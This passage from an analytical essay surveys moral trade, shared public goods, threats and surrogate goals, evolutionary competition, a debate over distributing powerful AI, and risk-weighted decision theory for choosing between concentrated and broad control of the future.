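A trade that benefits two groups can be bad by the standards of a third. If the majority would otherwise have left the distant galaxies empty, its deal with the utilitarians is a disaster for anyone who wants space to remain untouched. Ord calls such effects moral externalities and thinks they are unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views trade. He also thinks trade would probably make the world better by the correct moral view, even if nobody holds that view, because people's views cluster near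 it. That is a reason to expect improvement but not a near-best future, because if only a narrow range of futures is near-best, people could hold views close to the correct one and still not reach that range.

### Sharing the same resources

Groups that want the same galaxies may still be able to share them. Two moral views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, if hedonists care only about bliss and another group cares mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of people who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good". The compromise between hedonists, conservationists and scholars in the earlier voting example was also a hybrid good.

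An outcome that combines different groups' values can require little sacrifice. For example, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and could improve it while giving up almost nothing, a minority who cared a great deal could pay them to do it.

The gains are more limited when both views are linear. Suppose two groups each control half of the resources, so each can get 0.5 on its own. A hybrid that each group rates at 0.9 would be clearly better than no deal, but one that they rate at 0.4 would be worse. Even a perfect hybrid can only double what each group has. As Forethought points out in its essay on moral public goods, a hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is nearly ideal by the standards of a hundred different value systems.

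A good hybrid is hard to find if each view has its own very specific idea of the best use of resources. A society that produces the most bliss per unit of energy may contain no wisdom, and adding wisdom could remove most of the bliss. Two utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best would have the same problem.

Similar views can be the hardest to reconcile. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different deities, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Nobody can worship both deities in a way that satisfies both Annie and Bob, so the two have little to offer each other. Either could probably make a better deal with Claudia, because she wants something different.

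This is a serious problem for the galaxy example. As in the earlier auction, people with linear wants would buy the distant galaxies, and they would then have little to gain from trading with one another.

Perhaps few of these buyers have the right values. Forethought makes a rough guess that altruists are ten times as common among people with linear wants as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist of the relevant kind, altruists would make up about 1% of the buyers and, with equal wealth, would get about 1% of the distant galaxies. Some of these altruists would also have mistaken ideas about what is good.

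### Paying together for what everyone values a little

People whose strongest desires conflict may still share a weaker one. In *Moral public goods*, Paul Christiano imagines a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble. But each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps his coins because giving one away is worth only a hundredth as much to him.

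But if all thousand nobles give a coin, each gives up 1 and gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 in return. It is therefore consistent for every noble to refuse to give alone but favour a tax on all nobles.

More generally, suppose that N people each value a unit of private spending at 1 and a unit of the shared good at m, whoever pays for it. If only one person gives a unit to the shared good, that person loses 1 and gains m. If everyone gives a unit, each person loses 1 and gains Nm, so the deal benefits everyone if N is greater than 1/m. At m = 0.01, the deal needs more than 100 people.

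Forethought applies this to a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each person most wants to fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves, and values a flourishing civilisation there a thousandth as much. If they act alone, they all simulate themselves. If they agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets a thousand times as much value by their own standards. The agreement works even though their preferences are linear in resources, and nobody has to find a use of resources that suits a million different tastes.

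A second example uses present-day quantities of $100 trillion and 10 billion people. Each person gets steeply diminishing returns from basics such as food, but constant returns from simulations of themselves and from the shared good. Each values a dollar spent on their own simulations 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Basics | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
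|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, without coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Everyone equally, with coordination | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

With coordination, each dollar a person gives up adds $10 billion to the shared good, enough to outweigh even such a strong preference for simulations. On the model's satisfaction scale, each person goes from 260 without coordination to 505 with it. If there were fewer than 5 billion people, they would spend nothing on the shared good.

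Forethought thinks people could plausibly value private goods thousands or millions of times as much as shared ones. It doubts that the ratio would often be far higher, partly because so faint a preference for shared goods is hard to distinguish from none. Based on this range, it thinks moral public goods are a reason to add controllers, up to about a million.

### Getting everyone to pay

As the middle row of the table shows, spreading control is not enough, because everyone would like the others to fund the shared good while they keep their own money. An assurance contract addresses this problem by letting people promise to contribute only if enough others do. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody has a reason to hold out, but one mistake or one stubborn person can make it fail.

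If a contract requires fewer signatures, people are again tempted to let others pay. Forethought models a contract among 1,000 people with m = 0.01, in which each signatory pays $1 if at least 900 sign. If everyone decides separately and follows the same strategy, each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only about 33% of the time. With 100 million people and m = 0.00001, the chance of success is 0.001%, even though success would give each signatory $900 worth of value for $1.

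These results depend on there being no way to assign who signs and who doesn't. If exactly 900 of the 1,000 people had signed, none of the 900 would want to withdraw, because each would save $1 but lose $9 worth of the shared good. Choosing the 900 would be difficult, since everyone would rather be among the other 100.

Advanced technology might make free-riding worse. People who expected a request for money could alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about the shared good. Organisers could ask everyone who had ever cared about it, but only if they committed to this before people changed. Forethought doubts that any voluntary scheme will reliably work and prefers governments that can tax. But taxation takes money from people who place no value on the good, and a majority may not fund what a minority cares about.

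Spreading control among more people can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose there are 2,000 units of resources, and each person badly wants one unit for themselves and has a very slight interest in the shared good. A single ruler would keep one unit and spend 1,999 on the shared good, while a thousand people would keep one unit each and spend the remaining 1,000 on it. If people instead spent a fixed fraction of their resources on shared goods whatever the price, as many seem to do today, neither coordination nor the number of people in control would change the total spent on them.

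People may agree to fund goods that are not the best ones, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers or vast nature reserves that are worthless by some moral standards. Smaller groups can also make deals that compete with global ones. If a nationalist values a national project 100 times as much as a global one, a deal with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as a deal with 10 billion people worldwide.

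### How much trade adds to the future

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that a surviving future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value. According to Forethought, he raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of these arguments, then lowered it slightly, to 5–10%, after analysing them in more depth. He thinks a near-best future would most likely come about through a minority who reach the right values and trade for the resources to act on them.

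The estimate is low for several reasons. If people could prevent threats, MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would lead to a mostly-great future on the bounded views they consider, but probably not on linear ones. A majority might ban the most valuable activities, much as most rich countries ban psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist could regard as among the best goods money can buy. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody with the right values to trade with.

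The estimate is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. MacAskill is more confident in a weaker claim, that the expected value is "comfortably above 1%", and even this sets aside the risk of futures with vast suffering. Both figures date from August 2025, six months before Forethought's essay on moral public goods described how people with incompatible linear wants could gain from a deal. Such deals could justify a higher figure, but only if the goods people value in common are close to what matters most. People might, for instance, agree to fund happy human societies even if other kinds of minds could flourish far more with the same resources.

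### Whether one controller could do the same

A ruler who is unsure which moral view is correct could try to imitate these deals on their own. Bostrom (2009) proposed a "parliamentary model" as a metaphor for making decisions under moral uncertainty. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version in which each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small group of delegates could win, so the others have a reason to offer it something.

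In one example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty delegates count only human welfare and favour the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty care about pigs but not clams, ten care about all animals, and twenty represent an absolute ban on pork. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, because none of them strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord also suggest that the delegates should believe a lottery will decide, while the option with the most votes actually wins, so that a very unpopular option can't win by chance.

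Other proposals give each theory resources instead of votes. Kaczmarek and colleagues call their version a moral marketplace. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes Kathleen, who is torn between a theory that favors doing climate research and one that favors giving money to global health. The first theory can trade its share of her wages for some of the second's share of her working hours. She then does more climate research than an even-handed division of her time would allow, and gives all her money to global health.

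A ruler could divide the galaxies in the same way. If they were 99% confident in common-sense values and 1% confident in utilitarianism, the utilitarian delegates could give up their claim to the Milky Way in return for distant galaxies. This would be easier than a trade between real people, because a single ruler carries out both sides of the deal and nobody can cheat. But as in other bargaining between moral theories, the result would depend on whether the ruler considered the decisions together. If the parliament decided about the Milky Way first and everything else later, the utilitarians might have nothing left to offer by the second vote. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that considering all of a person's choices at once would be hopelessly complicated.

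The imaginary parliament gives delegates only to theories that the ruler already finds plausible, whereas a real minority can buy galaxies even if everyone else thinks its values are absurd. The method also helps only with uncertainty about what is right. A ruler who wants galaxies as collector's items, and doesn't care whether that is right, has no reason to use it.

Real trading partners, unlike imaginary ones, can also refuse a deal, which gives them some protection. Lloyd notes Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's point that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. A ruler who imagines the theories bargaining has to choose that outcome, and could choose one that leaves the less favoured theories with no bargaining power.

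The way groups fund moral public goods is even harder for a sole ruler to reproduce, because nobody else can share the cost. Forethought suggests a possible substitute called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it may contain a huge number of distant decision-makers who reason much as the ruler does. The ruler can't influence them, but choosing the shared good would be evidence that they choose it too. Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be most pleased to learn you had chosen, so under it the shared good could be worth funding even for a mostly selfish ruler. A ruler who rejected that theory, or doubted that such distant minds exist, would have no reason to stop spending everything on private wants.

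## How divided control can lose value

A sole ruler has nobody to trade with, but cannot be blackmailed either. When groups with different values share control, one group can commit to making the world worse by another's standards unless the other meets its demands. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such threats may be hard to prevent, and that they could make the future lose much of its value or "even end up worse than nothing".

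In Forethought's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. She threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Alice could also threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to stop producing it. Forethought worries less about this, because threatening to cause a specific harm usually gives her more leverage for the same resources.

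### When threats fail

Rational groups may carry out threats instead of settling, even though doing so usually leaves the threatener worse off too. The game of Chicken shows why. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) analyses a version in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each gets −9.

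The players could flip a coin to decide who dares, which would give each 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 by daring, so both reject the coin flip and dare. Each also has a reason to claim they expect to win, even if they don't. So players may fail to agree on a contract even when they could sign an unbreakable one.

A few executed threats could outweigh large gains from trade. Suppose that 99% of all resources go to the best possible use, and threateners use the other 1% to carry out the worst threats they can. If harm and good count equally, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If harm counts a hundred times as much as good, the future is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than extinction. If value is linear in resources, a 2% chance that threateners use half of all resources this way lowers expected value by as much as the certainty that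 they use 1%.

Harm could count for more on some of the moral views discussed earlier, or because suffering might be cheaper to produce than happiness.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people without such scruples.

The table gives Forethought's verdicts on whether trade and compromise would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column assumes that carried-out threats use a small but meaningful share of resources.

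| Moral view | With threats | If society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Good has an upper limit; good and bad count jointly; bad doesn't weigh much more | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Good has an upper limit; good and bad count separately; bad has a limit at least as large | Unlikely; value probably zero at most | Likely |
| The same, but bad has no limit or a far larger one | Unlikely; value probably negative | Likely |
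| Good has no upper limit; bad doesn't weigh much more | Uncertain; plausible only if rival views are unusually resource-compatible | Still doubtful |
| Good has no upper limit; bad weighs much more | Unlikely | Still doubtful |

Preventing threats makes the most difference on bounded views, because on linear views trade probably falls short even without threats. Forethought concludes that preventing threats is worth a considerable sacrifice.

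These verdicts are judgements without probabilities, and Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth. Little public research on the topic exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

### Banning threats or redirecting them

One remedy is to outlaw threats, but the law would have to distinguish them from ordinary bargaining. For example, Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. Threatening to commit a crime is often already a crime, and courts may refuse to enforce a contract signed under duress. Existing laws still allow many value-destroying threats, which Forethought takes as a sign that the distinction may be very hard to draw objectively. Groups that profit from threats also might not accept a ban or keep to it.

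Another proposal is to make threats harmless when they do happen. Caspar Oesterheld came up with the idea in 2016, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of someone who fears death threats and starts to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead. If the victim refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, nobody dies.

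Baumann stresses that the victim may still give in, so surrogate goals don't stop extortionists from gaining resources. For a surrogate goal to work, the extortionist must also believe the victim really cares about the sphere. People usually infer someone's values from their behaviour, but a good surrogate goal should hardly affect behaviour when there is no threat. Baumann's second article, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, calls this a tension between credibility and non-interference. He hopes that builders of advanced AI could resolve it by making their systems' goals visible to everyone.

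His other main worry is private information. The extortionist may know that killing is easier for them than making spheres, in which case they will threaten to kill. The victim can correct for this by making the surrogate goal a more tempting target, but that invites more extortion.

Having many groups makes this problem worse. If a victim's relatives all want the victim to live but each has a different surrogate goal, a death threat still pressures the whole family, while a threat to make one sphere pressures only the relative whose surrogate goal is to prevent that sphere.

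Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran the first experiments, using language models, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026). They wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens either to harm the model's user, for instance by spending $100 on advertisements attacking his business, or to burn the same amount of money. They wanted the model to give in equally often to both kinds of threat.

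Simply telling the models to adopt the goal worked poorly. Additional training on examples worked much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites any it finds as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on behaviour in other situations.

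The experiments tested how models respond to threats, but not whether an extortionist would switch to threatening the surrogate goal. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real victim might run advertisements of their own to limit the damage. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld study a more general remedy, called a safe Pareto improvement. Players agree in advance to replace a conflict with a version that has the same incentives but is at least as good for everyone, however they play it. Suppose one player in the game of Chicken can also concede, which gives the other 8 and the conceder nothing. Suppose too that the players can pay each other. They could then commit to each writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper, followed by actions and payments that turn every original payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. If both write "dare", each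 gets −2 instead of −9. If only one does, that player still gets 5, and the other gets 3 instead of 1. Neither has a reason to change tactics, so they needn't agree about who would have won.

But there is often more than one such agreement, and the players have to choose between them. In simulations of 350,000 random games, allowing payments made these agreements more common and more valuable, but tended to make choosing one harder because the players could then argue over how to divide the gains.

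### Majorities that ban what minorities value

A majority can destroy value without threatening anyone, by outlawing something that only a minority wants. Bans on psychedelic drugs may be an example. According to Forethought, a minority values these drugs highly, and they arguably do little social harm. Supporters of drug laws would dispute the claim about harm, but even if they are right, bans on other things could destroy value in this way.

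In the earlier galaxy example, utilitarians who made up 1% of the population bought the distant galaxies and got almost everything they wanted. Suppose the majority then bans minds designed for bliss, and the uses that remain legal produce a thousandth as much value by utilitarian standards. The utilitarians still own the galaxies, but the value of the future to them falls from nearly 1 to about 0.001. The majority may gain only the knowledge that something it finds distasteful isn't happening in galaxies it will never visit.

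The utilitarians would gladly pay to have the ban lifted. But if laws were for sale, a majority could pass bans just to be paid to repeal them, which would be another form of extortion.

A constitution could allow bans only on activities that harm others. This would protect the creation of bliss while still letting a majority ban the creation of suffering, and such a ban could do enormous good. But people would disagree about what counts as harm. Those who want space left untouched would consider every new settlement harmful, and those who doubt that digital minds can feel would not count mistreating them as harm.

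### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition between groups, rather than anyone's values, could also determine the future. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. One of his precedents is the rise of agriculture. Farming feeds more people per acre than foraging, so farmers could outnumber and displace foragers whether or not farming made anyone's life better.

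Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it can and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends part of its income on things it values for their own sake and grows by 1.5%. After a thousand years, the second group holds less than 1% of the total. If it cuts that spending to keep up, its values no longer shape how it uses its resources.

According to Forethought, divided control could lose value even if nearly everyone had the same moral view, because each group might fear falling behind if it acted on that view and others did not. False ideas could also displace true ones if they spread more easily. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates everything we care about.

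Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, points out that competition also tends to produce cooperation, as it did in multicellular organisms and human societies. He thinks it is unclear whether competition or deliberate decisions will shape the future, and doubts that ending large-scale competition would end suffering.

Assadi identifies three things that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders over attackers. If defenders had that advantage, the slower-growing group in the example could keep what it already had and spend it as it liked, though it might still lose the race for unclaimed galaxies.

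### Whether to distribute powerful AI

The balance between attack and defence also came up in the 2026 LessWrong debate between Herd and cousin_it. They mainly debated how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one or a few people, but they also disagreed about distributing it widely. Herd, who was fairly hopeful about a secure sole ruler, thought it more dangerous to give many people AI that could invent new weapons or build even stronger AI. He compared such AI to a gun that can turn into a nuclear bomb. He thought the most destructive person with access would then decide what happened to everyone else, as in the earlier model with lone destroyers.

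For distributing AI to be safe, Herd argued, defenders would have to be able to stop every kind of weapon, including engineered viruses, tiny assassin drones and weapons nobody has thought of yet. If there were twenty kinds of weapon and defenders had an independent 95% chance of being able to stop each one, they would have only a 36% chance of stopping all twenty. The alternative would be to watch everyone closely enough to catch them before they built anything dangerous, but whoever ran the surveillance would hold the concentrated power that distributing AI was supposed to avoid.

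His opponent replied that the power needed to threaten the world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. Someone's AI could cure a virus that another person made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Only powerful countries can build nuclear weapons, and powerful countries have always been able to kill vast numbers of people, as the Mongol conquests showed. Small AIs would mostly help ordinary people look after themselves and resist the powerful on a small scale.

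A commenter objected that this was a bet on defence winning against every weapon that individuals could build. History can't settle this, because a single exception could end civilisation. Cousin_it conceded that someone might build a machine in a basement and use it to hold the world to ransom, but thought stronger AIs elsewhere might discover the danger first. He thought the danger from overlords was much more certain. Herd's case also rests mostly on general reasoning. He admitted that he was no military technologist and hadn't tracked down existing research.

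Despite their disagreement, they would both prefer to avoid either arrangement, by not building such powerful AI at all or by building AI that acts on good values instead of obeying particular people. Herd also limited his argument to AI that could threaten humanity's existence, and thought that wide access to somewhat weaker models might make the world safer.

Billions of people could also share control of the future without each having their own AI powerful enough to destroy it. Another commenter suggested that everyone could use the same powerful AI, under restrictions the public chose democratically. Herd likewise thought a small group in charge of an AI would be much safer if the public directed it.

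### What better institutions could fix

Threats are the source of loss most closely tied to divided control, because they require at least two parties with different values. Better institutions could make threats rarer or less harmful, but nobody has shown how to eliminate them while leaving the parties free to bargain.

Evolutionary competition requires several powers that act independently, which is different from many people having a say. A democratic world government could represent billions of people and still stop groups from outgrowing or attacking one another. It could also keep the most dangerous technology out of private hands. The losses from competition and from lone attackers therefore come mainly from weak institutions.

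Majority bans result from how decisions are made, and a sole ruler could impose the same bans. Giving minorities their own territory would protect them, but more independent territories could threaten and compete with one another more freely. A government strong enough to prevent that could also enforce a majority's bans in every galaxy, and anyone who seized it would become a sole ruler.

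## How attitudes to risk change the choice

Nobody can know in advance how a sole ruler or shared institutions would turn out, so the choice between them depends partly on how much risk to accept. Suppose concentrated control has a 30% chance of producing a best feasible future, worth 1, a 60% chance of a future worth 0, and a 10% chance of one worth −0.5, which is worse than extinction. Suppose also that broad control is certain to produce a future worth 0.2. These figures are invented, and the values measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk, such as total wellbeing.

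The expected value of concentrated control is 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.25, so it beats broad control by 0.05. But it has a 70% chance of ending in a future no better than extinction. Someone could agree with every figure and still think an extra 0.05 is too little reward for that risk.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Maximising expected value does not allow for that judgement, but risk-weighted expected utility, an alternative developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak, does. As Buchak (2017) explains in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, the calculation starts with the worst outcome and adds the improvements on it one at a time. It multiplies each improvement by r(p) instead of its probability p, where the function r represents the chooser's attitude to risk.

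In the example, the future is certain to be worth at least −0.5. There is a 90% chance that it is better than that by at least 0.5, and a 30% chance that it is better by a further 1. Therefore

risk-weighted value = −0.5 + 0.5 × r(0.9) + 1 × r(0.3).

If r(p) = p, this is the expected value, 0.25. A risk-averse chooser's r gives unlikely improvements proportionately less weight. With r(p) = p², for example, r(0.9) is 0.81 and r(0.3) is 0.09, so concentrated control scores −0.5 + 0.405 + 0.09 = −0.005. Broad control still scores 0.2, because a certain outcome keeps its value whatever r is.

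| Attitude to risk | Score of concentrated control | Score of broad control |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, r(p) = √p | 0.52 | 0.2 |
| Neutral, r(p) = p | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| r(p) = p^1.13 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| r(p) = p^1.5 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| r(p) = p² | −0.005 | 0.2 |

Most of the fall between the neutral row and the last row occurs because the good outcome contributes less. In the last row, the best feasible future contributes 0.09 instead of 0.30, while the future worth −0.5 subtracts 0.095 instead of 0.05.

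The ranking flips when the exponent is about 1.13, which is very mild risk aversion. An example from Pettigrew (2022), *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, helps to show how mild. Sheila, a birdwatcher, gets the same pleasure from every new species. She is certain to see 49 at one nature reserve, and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. With an exponent of 1.13, she would prefer even 46 species for certain to the gamble.

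Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is rational and a slightly narrower range is reasonable. Someone who always stays at home because driving might cause an accident is consistent but puts too much weight on the worst case. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2022), Buchak places the limit near the point where someone cares five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. For functions of the form p^k, this limit is an exponent of about 2.58, which gives concentrated control a score of −0.07. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about the bet even if they agreed about every value and probability.

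### Maximin and diminishing returns

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case, is the limit of this kind of risk aversion. Only the worst possible outcome of each option matters, however unlikely it is. The worst case is −0.5 under concentrated control and 0.2 under broad control, so maximin favors broad control. It would still do so if concentrated control had only a one in a billion chance of the bad future and otherwise led to the best feasible one. But if broad control had any chance of a future worth −0.6, maximin would favor concentrated control.

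Diminishing returns are a more familiar reason for caution. Suppose the benefit of a future is the square root of its distance above the worst outcome. The futures worth −0.5, 0, 0.2 and 1 then have benefits of 0, 0.71, 0.84 and 1.22. Broad control is better, with a benefit of 0.84 against an expected 0.79 for concentrated control. The chooser follows ordinary expected utility theory but thinks that going from 0 to 1 matters less than going from −0.5 to 0.

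Buchak's theory also permits choices that diminishing returns can't explain, such as those in a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both decisions are about whether to trade an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so expected utility theory requires the same answer each time, however little the extra millions are worth.

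With r(p) = p², the answers can differ because a drop from certainty to a 99% chance of winning reduces the weight by about 0.02, while a drop from 11% to 10% reduces it by only about 0.002. Someone could similarly reject concentrated control because it gives up a guaranteed decent future.

### Counting risk aversion twice

All these calculations need values that don't already depend on attitudes to risk. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses gambles to define its scale of value, so applying r(p) = p² to that scale would count risk aversion twice. For example, a 20% chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would score 0.04, although by definition it is exactly as good as a certain future worth 0.2.

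A risk-averse person would give different numbers from the start. Suppose the original values measure total wellbeing and r(p) = p². They would swap the certain future for a chance of a best feasible one only if that chance were at least 45%, because 0.45² is about 0.2. Broad control is therefore worth 0.45 to them on Forethought's scale. By similar reasoning, the bad future is worth −1.37. The expected value of concentrated control is then 0.16, so broad control is better without any further adjustment.

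Even these new numbers don't fully capture Buchak's theory. They make concentrated control clearly better than extinction, but her formula, applied directly to wellbeing, makes it slightly worse than extinction. The scale assumes the standard axioms of expected utility theory. People who choose as in Allais's puzzle violate one of those axioms, so no single set of gamble-based values can represent their preferences in every case.

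Whether it makes sense to add risk aversion depends on what the values mean. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, distinguish two ways of understanding expected value. On the first, there are independent facts about how much better one outcome is than another. On the second, the theory itself defines "how much better". Risk aversion is a separate consideration only on the first. Pettigrew relies on such independent facts when he measures goodness by the total balance of pleasure over pain.

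A critic could object that Sheila's attitude to risk isn't really independent of how much she values the outcomes. If she prefers 49 species to an even chance of 100, perhaps she doesn't value 100 species more than twice as much as 49. Pettigrew answers this by stipulating that each species brings her the same pleasure and that she cares about nothing else. The objection is harder to answer for whole futures, because people have much less idea of what it would mean for one to be exactly twice as good as another.

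### Risk aversion and extinction

Longtermists hold that ensuring a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. Pettigrew argues that those who accept risk aversion may have to conclude that extinction is better than survival. He doesn't endorse this conclusion, and says many people will see it as a reason to reject longtermists' theory of value or their consequentialism.

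He imagines one charity that lowers the probability of human extinction by one in 100,000, and another that raises it by the same amount by working towards a painless end to humanity. In his model, a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one, and the happy future is as good as the miserable one is bad. The first charity has a much higher expected value. But if r(p) = p^k and k is 1.5 or more, the second charity does better.

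This happens because both extreme futures are unlikely. With k = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The weight on the miserable future rises slightly, from one in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million, and is now nearly five times the weight on the happy one. Survival looks bad mainly because the theory gives almost no weight to a small chance of something wonderful.

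Pettigrew finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction but depends on other assumptions. With k = 1.5, the result reverses if art, knowledge and similar goods make the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, but with k = 1.6, it holds even if they make that future eight times as good. It can also reverse if both charities spend some of their money on improving the future humanity would have if it survives.

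Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that even a very risk-averse person would have better options than hastening extinction. Such a person could work against possible causes of a miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Reducing the chance of misery by a given amount does more good if that probability shifts to better futures rather than to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that realistic attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely.

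The dispute matters for the choice of control because Pettigrew suggests that a miserable future might be one where a small oligarchy enslaves most people. In the running example, concentrated control scores below extinction once the exponent exceeds about 1.97. Broad control scores 0.2, which is better than both, so this isn't a reason to choose extinction.

In their reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also suggest improving the bet. Suppose a safeguard replaced the 10% chance of a future worth −0.5 with a 10% chance of one worth 0. The expected value of concentrated control would rise to 0.30, and the exponent at which the ranking flips from 1.13 to 1.34. Someone with r(p) = p² would still refuse, because they would give a 30% chance of success a weight of only 0.09.

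### Tiny chances of enormous value

The bet in the example has a 30% chance of success, but if value has no upper limit, maximising expected value can also favour bets that almost always fail. Suppose concentrated control had a one in a trillion chance of success and otherwise led to a future worth 0. It would still have a higher expected value than broad control if success were worth more than 200 billion. Philosophers often call the willingness to take such bets fanaticism, though Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness.

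A series of sensible-looking trades can lead someone to give up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times as large and only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10^50,000 years, and almost certainly dies that night.

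Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of risky choices has to accept one of three unattractive results:

- It is reckless, so it sometimes gives up a certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a larger one.
- It is timid, so it sometimes refuses a slightly greater risk however much larger the prize becomes.
- It is non-transitive, so one option can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

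Risk aversion of Buchak's kind doesn't prevent recklessness if value is unlimited. Setting r(p) = p² raises the prize needed to justify a gamble, but a large enough prize always exists. A one in a trillion chance of success beats 0.2 if success is worth more than 2 × 10²³. Each of the devil's trades also still makes the ticket almost ten times as good, so the person takes all of them.

An upper limit on value prevents recklessness but leads to timidity. Beckstead and Thomas warn that on timid theories, events in distant parts of the universe that nobody can influence may greatly affect which action is best. They are especially doubtful about a lower limit. Ignoring sufficiently small probabilities is also timid, because no prize, however large, could then justify a tiny drop in probability that took it below the threshold.

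People who are unsure whether recklessness is right may not avoid it either. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who use expected utility theory to deal with uncertainty about value must be reckless themselves if they give reckless theories any credence.

Rejecting fanaticism doesn't rule out the running bet, because a 30% chance is far from tiny. The objection to fanaticism is stronger if the only argument for concentrated control is that a random ruler has perhaps a one in a million chance of aiming for a near-best future. But a linear view of value doesn't by itself require anyone to take that chance. As Forethought notes, someone could judge a fanatical gamble to be better in prospect and still accept a moral rule against taking it.

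### When there is no expected value

Comparing 0.25 with 0.20 also assumes that both options have an expected value. In the running example they do, because no outcome is below −0.5 or above 1. But a best feasible future is only at the 99.99th percentile, so the scale allows rare futures that are far better, and others could be far worse than −0.5. Wilkinson worries that such extremes make the future's expected value undefined.

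One of his examples is the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + ⋯. The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can give any total. The game therefore has no expected value, and neither does any option with even the slightest chance of leading to it.

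Wilkinson offers a model of the distant future that has the same problem as the imaginary game. In it, civilisation spreads to many places that the expansion of the universe eventually separates. Each settlement may die out or found new ones. Because a disaster in one can't reach the others, the number of settlements could keep growing for an extremely long time. An average year in a settlement could be good or bad. Extremely large positive and negative totals are unlikely, but still too likely for the total to have a defined average.

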